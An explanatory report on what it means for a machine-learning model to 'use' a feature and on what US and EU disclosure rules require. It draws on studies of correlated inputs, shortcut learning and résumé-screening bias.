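# Can developers truthfully state which features a learned model uses?

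## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A machine-learning model is a program that uses a formula to turn inputs into an output, such as a score, a category or a piece of text. The details of the formula are learned from examples. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to flag scans. Developers often state which factors a model evaluates, and in several areas of law they have to. Whether such a statement is true depends on how the model learned its criteria and on what "uses" means.

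A lender might have records of 100,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. The developer picks a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which range from a handful in a simple model to billions in a large neural network. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are poor. A training program compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes, calculates how changing each weight would affect the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Nobody enters a rule such as "refuse applicants whose debts exceed half their income". If the finished model behaves that way, it is because weights with that effect fit the records. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise describes developers as designing the rules of training, but not the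 specific behaviors that result.

As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts, researchers used to transform raw data by hand into the quantities they thought a model would need. A deep neural network instead builds its own intermediate quantities. One network, trained only to label photographs, developed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies as intermediate steps in detecting cars. Developers still choose the data, the inputs and the definition of a correct answer, so they have considerable, though indirect, influence over the criteria.

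### Input variables and learned features

An input variable is a piece of data that the model receives, such as income or the text of a résumé. A learned feature is a pattern in the inputs that the model came to detect and respond to during training, whether or not anyone named it. The two may be nearly the same in a credit model with five numerical inputs, but they differ in a résumé screener, where the input variable is a block of text. That text describes the applicant's skills, experience and education, which may be the employer's stated criteria, but it also varies in sentence length, stock phrases, section order and polish. Any of these could become a learned feature, but a list of inputs would include only "résumé text."

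There is good evidence that language models respond to style when they screen applicants. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common, had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write alternative versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. With content quality controlled, the major models' bias toward their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), which included cover letters written by the newer GPT-5, also reported a preference that does not reflect candidate quality.

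To isolate the effect of presentation, a tester has to vary it while keeping the qualifications the same. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does this with 102 candidate profiles, each in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, an AI-polished version, and one with the scrambled layout that document extraction can produce. Of the 510 résumés, 505 passed an automatic check for unchanged content. Even with such a test, "writing style" is still the researchers' label for whatever changes the score, which could be rhythm, vocabulary, or several things at once.

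*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both a component inside a model and a property of the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object called features, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. An engineer who reports finding "the feature for seniority" may therefore mean a direction in the model's internal numbers, while a compliance officer will probably think of something in the applicant's file.

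### Receiving, relying and representing

"The model uses the applicant's employment history" can mean that the model receives the history as an input, which a list of inputs is enough to show. It can also mean that the output depends on the history, so that a different history would have produced a different score. Showing this requires an experiment on the inputs. Or it can mean that the model's internal computation represents the history and acts on that representation, which requires an experiment on the internals to show.

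*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines dependence exactly. An input x is influential on a function f(x, y) if there are values x₁, x₂ and y such that f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). In other words, changing x while keeping the other inputs fixed can change the output. To state that a model relies on a feature, a developer would also need to specify what is held fixed. The model relies on the feature if the output changes when the feature changes and everything else in that specified set stays the same. Datta and colleagues also require that adding an input with no effect on outcomes should not change a verdict about use. Under this requirement, which they call the dummy property, a model does not count as relying on an input merely because it receives it.

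Robot control also shows that a model can receive an input without its behavior depending on it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements, in a simulated workspace. They kept the starting scene fixed and swapped the instruction for one describing another task possible in that scene. When one scene served for ten different tasks, so that only the instruction identified the goal, the robot followed the swapped instruction on 97% of trials. When each task had its own arrangement of objects, the robot followed the swapped instruction on only 0% to 1% of trials and nearly always completed the task that the layout suggested. It still completed that task on 97% to 100% of trials when the instruction was gibberish.

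Two papers had already reported signs of this. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model's success on the object-arrangement tasks was largely unchanged when the instruction was blank, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot making almost the same movements after an instruction of random characters. The instruction probably added nothing during training on these tasks because the layout already identified the task. But this outcome isn't inevitable, since a second model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction on 28% of such trials, did the scene's own task on 30%, and completed neither on 42%. The difference between the two models would not appear in a diagram of their inputs.

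High accuracy does not show whether a model uses a feature. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on visual benchmarks with and without the images. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them.

A model can also carry information internally without acting on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count squares and rectangles. Such a model divides the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch at each layer. In the final layers, a simple classifier (a "probe") could read the total count from the numbers for a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those numbers with ones from an image with a different count, the prediction stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, but the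 replacement changed the prediction. The model plainly uses the count somewhere, since it was trained to count, but it doesn't use the easily readable copy in the late object patches. This is a toy setting, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

A study of medical images comes closer to people's worries about protected attributes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, could read a patient's sex from models' internal numbers with a score of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then subtracted the part of those numbers that a linear formula could predict from sex, and retrained a classifier for findings such as pneumonia. Its score fell by less than 0.001 on average. Removing heart failure in the same way lowered the score by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to read (0.774).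 The subtraction removes only the linear signal, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterward, so the result shows only that the retrained classifier made little use of the linear signal.

Whether an idle signal counts as a "representation" depends partly on the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding under which a system represents a property, for a given task, only if it uses the information to perform that task. Many engineers use "represents" more loosely, for any property a probe can detect. The looser usage may lead developers to overstate or understate what a model uses, because a signal that is idle in one task may be active in another. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an internal score for how expert a language model takes its user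 to be. The score shifted with the user's stated race and gender, but the reading level of the answers mostly did not. When they pushed the same internal direction toward "novice" in a hiring task, one model's rate of "yes" answers fell from 78% to 53%. This shows that the representation can affect hiring answers, but not how much it affects them without the intervention.

### One decision and the whole model

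Explaining why a model refused one applicant is also different from describing what the model weighs overall. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past year and anyone whose debts exceed half their income. If 1% of applicants have a recent bankruptcy and 30% have debts that high, then "most refusals are due to high debt" is a fair description of the model, but high debt is a false reason to give an applicant with small debts and a recent bankruptcy.

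Reliance is harder to test when an applicant has both a bankruptcy and high debts. The model still refuses if only the bankruptcy is erased or only the debts are lowered, so a tester who changes one input at a time would reach the absurd conclusion that the decision relied on neither. The tester has to change both, together or one after the other, to see that each is sufficient for refusal. So even for a single person and a model with two written rules, the answer depends on what the tester changes and what stays fixed.

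### Two inputs that always agree

With learned weights the difficulty goes deeper, because the training data may not settle which input the model relies on. Suppose a screening model has two inputs: whether an applicant holds a professional license, and whether the applicant attended a certain college. In the training data only that college taught for the license and every graduate obtained it, so the two inputs are identical for everyone, 1 and 1 or 0 and 0. The model's score is w₁ × license + w₂ × college. Here are three possible models:

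| Weights (license, college) | Both | Neither | License only | College only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the "both" and "neither" columns occur in training, and the models agree on those, so no measure of accuracy on such data can distinguish them. Their outputs differ when only one input changes. A developer who writes "the model evaluates professional licenses" would be right about the model with weights (1, 0) and wrong about the one with weights (0, 1), although the two perform identically on the training data.

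Any weights that sum to 1 fit equally well, including (100, −99). Offsetting weights like these do occur in fitted models. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses a model containing the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, where X₁ and X₂ were nearly identical and irrelevant to the outcome. The two parts cancel when X₁ and X₂ are equal.

The fitted weights can depend on technical choices unrelated to licenses. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of two standard fitting methods that penalize large weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it splits the weight equally. Lasso regression penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 for all three models in the table, but in practice lasso tends to put all the weight on one input.

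Many real inputs are strongly correlated, though few are identical. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lender that retrains the same credit model on the same data, changing only the random seed. Income can rank as the top factor in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings come from an attribution method, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output, but the table above shows the same ambiguity without one.

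There are two reasonable ways to test whether the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) relies on the license. If we remove the license from a graduate's application and leave the college in place, the score drops from 1 to 0.5. If we remove both, as if the applicant had never enrolled, the score drops to 0, as it does in the other two models. The first test has a drawback. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that changing one of several correlated inputs tests the model in regions with no nearby data. In this case, no unlicensed graduate appeared in the training data, and one may never apply.

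The population matters as much as the change. If a second college starts to teach for the license, some applicants will have the license without the first college's degree, and the three models will score them 1, 0 and 0.5. Datta and colleagues include the population in their measure of influence. For a single input, they measure how often the decision changes when a randomly chosen person's value for that input is replaced with another random person's. Suppose the employer interviews anyone who scores above 0.5, and half the applicants have both license and degree while half have neither. The influence of the license is then 1/2 for the model with weights (1, 0), zero for (0, 1), and 1/4 for (0.5, 0.5). Among applicants who all hold the license, its influence is zero for every model, because the replacement never changes the input's value.

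Xie and Alanwar's robot results show that whether a trained model uses a feature can depend greatly on the population of scenes it is tested on. One version, trained on both kinds of scene, followed swapped instructions on 98% of trials in one kind and 0% in the other. An average over equal numbers of each would be 49%, which is far from the rate in either kind.

A claim about reliance therefore has to specify the change, what stays fixed, and the population. For example, anyone with access to the model and the applications can check the claim that "among this year's graduate applicants, removing the license and leaving the rest of the application alone lowers the score by half a point." Readers can't tell from "the model considers professional licenses" which row of the table describes the model.

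## What do disclosure rules require companies to say?

Disclosure rules use words such as "factors," "characteristics," "parameters" and "logic," usually without specifying whether the word means an input variable or a learned feature. They rarely require a claim as specific as "removing the license lowers the score by half a point."

Disclosure rules impose four kinds of duty. A company may have to list its model's inputs, state the criteria it intends the model to apply, give the reasons for one decision, or explain the logic of the whole system. A lender, for example, might list "income, debts and employment history" as inputs and "ability to repay" as an intended criterion. It might give an applicant the reason "We refused your application because your debts are too high." To explain the system's logic, it might say "Debts above half of income lower the score sharply, especially for people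 new to their jobs."

A lender can copy its inputs from a data specification and its intended criteria from the design documents. Neither source contains the reasons or the logic, which depend on what the model learned. The main rules in the United States and the European Union divide as follows.

| Rule | What the company must describe | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Reasons for one decision | In force |
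| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Inputs and intended criteria | Enforced since July 2023 |
| AI Video Interview Act (Illinois) | Intended criteria, and how the AI works | In force since 2020 |
| Privacy regulations on automated decisions (California) | Inputs and logic | Effective January 1, 2027 |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Inputs and reasons for one decision | Effective January 1, 2027; enforcement on hold |
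| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 (EU) | Logic | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 (EU) | Logic and reasons for one decision | Article 13 postponed to December 2027 for credit and hiring |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (EU) | Logic of rankings | In force since February 2024 |

### Inputs and intended criteria

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will use to assess them. The employer must also disclose the type and source of the data, on its website or on request. Since the notice comes before the assessment, an employer can write it from the job description and the vendor's brochure. The wording rests on the assumption that the tool will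 use the qualifications its designers intended.

The same law bars employers from using a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, but the audit does not check the notice. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. This ratio doesn't show which features produced the difference. The three models that weight a license and a college differently would get the same audit results if the two inputs agreed for every applicant. An employer could then pass the audit even if its notice named the license and its model used only the college.

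Illinois has a similar rule for recorded video interviews. Before the interview, an employer that uses AI to analyze the recording must get the applicant's consent and explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants." Read literally, "uses" refers to what the trained model does. Suppose a vendor trained a model on past interviewers' ratings, intending it to judge communication skills, but it responds mainly to the lighting. An employer that listed "communication skills" would then be making a false statement. But "general types" allows answers too broad to test easily, and the act places its duties on the employer, who may know only what the vendor intended.

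California's regulations require a business to know more about its model, even for a notice about inputs. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a notice that a business must give before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan or a job. Among other things, the notice must name the categories of personal information that affect the output. Some inputs may have no effect, as with the robot's instructions, so a business that copies its list of inputs into the notice may name too many categories. To be sure a category belongs, the business would need to know the weights or test whether changing the information changes the output.

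Many systems fall outside the California rules, which apply only if the business exceeds a threshold of revenue or data processing and the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan summarizes the test, a human is sufficiently involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A résumé screener that ranks candidates for a recruiter who meets this test would therefore not be covered, even if its ranking affected who got the job.

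### Reasons for a credit decision

Among disclosure rules, US credit law has required reasons for individual decisions the longest. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't just cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored."

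This wording fits a traditional scorecard, in which a lender awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary suggests two methods of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed. The other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the passing score is 100:

| | Income | Debts | Time in job | Total |
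|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 42 | 33 | 27 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 60 | 28 | 34 | 122 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 18 points short on debts and only 2 short on income, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 13 short on debts, so income is the main reason. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, and the commentary permits either one, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. So even for a model that anyone can read, "the principal reason" depends partly on the choice of comparison. The lender can still be sure that the model scored each factor it names.

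A neural network doesn't assign separate points to income and debts, so a lender that uses one needs an attribution method to divide the score among the inputs, and may get the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues reported. The problem is worse under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the credit scores that lenders buy. It requires disclosure of up to four key factors that lowered a person's score, in order of importance. That requirement makes sense only if a correct order exists and someone can determine it.

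Regulation B is less strict about explanations. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. But the lender must name any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is obscure. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If a model learned to use a strange factor and that factor was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, which it can do only if it knows the model used it.

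The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied this reasoning to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender may not tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form, a checklist of common reasons such as "length of employment," if the real reason is something else. A lender that cut a customer's credit because of spending behavior would have to describe that behavior in more detail than "purchasing history." This comes close to requiring lenders to describe the learned feature as well as the input variable.

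Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, regardless of the status of the two circulars. The 2026 amendment that removed the effects test from Regulation B concerned discrimination, not the content of these notices.

### Colorado's rules on unexplained decisions

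In 2026 Colorado's regulator proposed treating a company's inability to explain a decision as a violation in itself. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14. The act replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about matters such as credit, housing, jobs, insurance or health care.

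The duties apply when the output "materially influences" the decision, so having a human reviewer doesn't automatically exempt a tool. Small companies are not exempt either. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves out tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. This is a significant gap because a language model that summarizes résumés has learned what to mention and what to omit, and an applicant can lose a job over an omitted license as well as a low score.

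After an unfavorable decision, the deployer (the company using the model) has 30 days to send the person a disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the bill describes the disclosure as a plain-language account of the technology's role, with details left to the attorney general. The attorney general filed draft rules on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required deployers to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. A deployer would not comply with the act if it was "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" why the technology influenced the decision, or how the technology used the person's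 data.

Federal credit law implies the same result, since a lender that must give accurate reasons can't lawfully use a model that prevents it from doing so. The August draft made this explicit and extended it well beyond credit. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that employers can't use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons behind an individual output.

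The draft required less of developers. It said they "should" include instructions, "as appropriate," for determining the reasoning and primary factors behind an output. They also had to describe the tool's limitations and risks, but only those they already knew about. The deployer had to list the types and sources of data only to the extent that the developer supplied that information, but its duty to explain the reasons had no such limit. An employer could therefore violate the rules because the developer didn't know something that the employer had no way to find out.

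The draft's examples set a lower standard than its general language. Under those examples, a statement that a decision "was based on the applicant's credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. These are input variables, and a deployer could name them without knowing what pattern the model had found in them. But the statement would be inaccurate if length of employment had made no difference to the decision, so the deployer would at least need to test whether the model relied on each variable.

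One clause went further and could apply to learned features. If a principal reason rested on an inference from personal data, the deployer had to identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects an applicant because of inferences about socioeconomic status, drawn from employment history and location. Such an inference is easy to report if a vendor calculates an "estimated socioeconomic status" and stores it in a database, but if it exists only as a pattern of numbers inside a network, someone has to find it, name it, and show that the model used it. The X-ray models contained a signal for patients' sex but made little use of it, so detecting an inference isn't enough to show that it influenced a decision.

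Elsewhere in the draft, "inference" meant something much simpler. A bank that sent a debt to collections could write that it did so because of inferences about the customer's likelihood of repaying, based on location, credit score and payment history. But the bank built the model to predict the likelihood of repaying, so this notice gives only the model's purpose and some of its inputs, not what the model inferred to make that prediction. Few companies would probably look for hidden inferences if the regulator accepted this wording.

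The clauses would have had little effect on most loan refusals, because a lender that sends the federal notice of reasons would satisfy Colorado's rule by adding information about the tool and the applicant's rights. IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations* notes that a deployer need not disclose trade secrets but must tell the person that it is withholding something.

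The quotations above come from the August draft. They show how much disclosure the regulator was willing to require, but they can't be relied on for the current wording. The department issued a revised draft on October 6, held a hearing on October 26, and adopted a further revision in November, with different rule numbers. A company drafting a notice needs to check both clauses against the November text.

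Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, dates the adoption to November 19 and describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, recounts that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until two weeks after the judge rules.

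Much of the argument over the drafts concerned time and cost. AFSA (2026), a trade association of lenders, warned that its members might have two months or less to build compliance programs once the requirements were settled. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups, which also feared conflicts with existing laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules.

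The Chamber's objection to the test of material influence bears more directly on what "uses" means. The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone can't show that a recruiter relied on a score. We would also need to know what the recruiter would have done with a different score, but the recruiter can't forget the score and decide again. Because the employer is much better placed than the applicant to record how the decision was made, a presumption that the employer can rebut seems reasonable.

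The adopted rules keep a presumption that AI scores mattered to the decision. In an example that Staney quotes, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at their AI scores. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the work samples and interviews, but a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list can't. A decision that went against the software's output also counts as evidence for the employer.

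The Chamber made two other requests that would change what outsiders can check. It wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed, human-written criteria, such as eligibility cutoffs. Developers can state those tools' criteria with the most confidence, so the exclusion would limit the duty to explain to the systems that are hardest to explain. The Chamber also wanted companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score rather than the score itself, since competitors or fraudsters might use scores to reconstruct the model. That risk is real when someone can collect many scores, but an applicant who never sees the score is unlikely to notice if the stated reasons don't fit it.

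Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. The privacy organization EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the proposals a positive step but told the October hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision. Thornhill argued that people can't make much use of a right to human review unless they can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them, which a list of data categories would not let them do.

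### The logic of the system

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

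In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. It could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

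That suggestion is close to this report's definition of reliance, and a company can follow it without knowing the model's internals. It can rerun the model with a higher income or fewer debts and report what happens. The result will be about input variables, and choosing which ones to change will still be difficult, as with the applicant who had both a bankruptcy and high debts. But this ruling describes an explanation that a company could test more clearly than any other rule on individual decisions does.

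Companies can't refuse to disclose information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

California's right of access has a similar aim. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a consumer can learn how the technology processed their information to generate the output, including the parameters and the output itself. In machine learning, "parameters" normally means weights. These would fully explain the model that gives half its weight to a license and half to a college, but a consumer would learn nothing from the billions of weights in a large network, much like the formula that the EU court considered inadequate. To comply, a business with such a network would need to be able to describe the network's behavior in some other way.

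Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring and hiring, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable." A developer could therefore arguably comply by stating that the system provides little such information. Article 13 is written as though developers know how to make outputs interpretable, but it does not require them to list the criteria the system has learned.

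Article 86 gives a person affected by such a system's output the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken." The decision here is the deployer's, so a bank might say that the score was low, that an employee reviewed it, and that the bank does not lend below a certain score. This could be a true and complete account of the bank's procedure without explaining why the score was low. Courts have not yet settled whether "main elements" includes the factors that produced the score.

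Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, including Article 13, to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk. The classification rules were also postponed, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

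Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms the main parameters of the systems that recommend content to users, including the criteria that are "most significant" and the reasons for their relative importance. This assumes that somebody knows which criteria matter most and why, which is true for part of a typical system. A learned model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and engineers write a formula that combines the predictions into a ranking. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the formula gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5. The people who chose those weights could explain them, but they did not choose the features the model used to predict whether a particular user would reply to a particular post, and the formula doesn't record those features.

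## Why do models rely on features nobody intended?

Twitter's model picked up whatever patterns in past activity predicted replies, because training favors any pattern that reduces error. Many of these patterns are sensible, but some predict the right answer for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers call these learned features shortcuts. For example, if a company's past hires mostly used the same résumé template, a screening model trained on those hires might learn to favor that template.

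*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could get the right answers from at least three features: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training data indicated that the network should use shape, though this seems obvious to people.

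### Why easy patterns win

When several patterns fit the data, a model tends to rely on the one that is easiest to learn. The model that scores applicants on a license and a college shows why. Everyone in its training data still has both (correct score 1) or neither (correct score 0), but suppose the records now store the license as 0 or 1 and the college as 0 or 3, which makes the college the larger signal. The weights for the license (w₁) and the college (w₂) both start at zero.

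Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the value of its input, so the college's weight grows three times as fast as the license's. The error reaches zero when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which happens at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. A graduate's score of 1 consists of 0.1 from the license and 0.9 from the college, and an applicant with only the license would score 0.1. The license is also a perfect predictor, but training stops before its weight grows past 0.1.

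In a table of numbers, engineers can avoid this by putting the inputs on the same scale. Images have no equally simple remedy. In an image, an easy pattern is one the network can compute in a few steps, such as a color or texture. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) similarly describes networks as tending to learn easier features instead of those that make up the object.

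Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside at random before training. This test catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the test examples contain the same coincidences. In the stars and moons experiment, the location rule did very well on new pictures with the usual placement.

### Equal scores, different features

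D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations. In one, the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and they may know things that the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate model for such photographs would have to use the ink. In the other, the intended features would work just as well, but nothing in training favors them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other data.

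To see how much models from the same training process can differ, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two of these models disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of certain objects and about 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in more varied settings.

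In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on a specific shortcut. They trained 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. They compared each version's rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking." The difference shows whether the model associates the profession with women or men. All 100 versions were about equally good at the task, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. But their gender associations varied widely, and the correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

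If a developer tests one of these versions and truthfully reports a weak association with gender, retraining the model on the same data could produce a version for which the report is false. A statement about learned features therefore applies to only one set of weights.

Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different representatives from groups of highly correlated variants. The models performed similarly for British people, who supplied the training data. Their performance for other people varied much more and was only weakly correlated with their performance for British people (0.135).

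### Horses, pneumonia and COVID-19

Shortcuts are also known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when their faces were hidden.

The best-known machine equivalent also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores, and a sincere developer would have said they recognized horses by how horses look. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming the source, and one classifier, an older type called a Fisher vector model, relied on it. When the researchers removed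 the tag, the model could no longer recognize the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse."

Removing the tag hardly affected the other classifier, a neural network, which relied on a different shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around airplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Even a careful review of the original photographs would not have revealed this feature, because the developers' software added it.

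The classic case in medicine is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers would have sincerely said that it uses signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

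A pneumonia-detection model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone would give an AUC of 0.861. Within each institution, where knowing the institution can't help, the model's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

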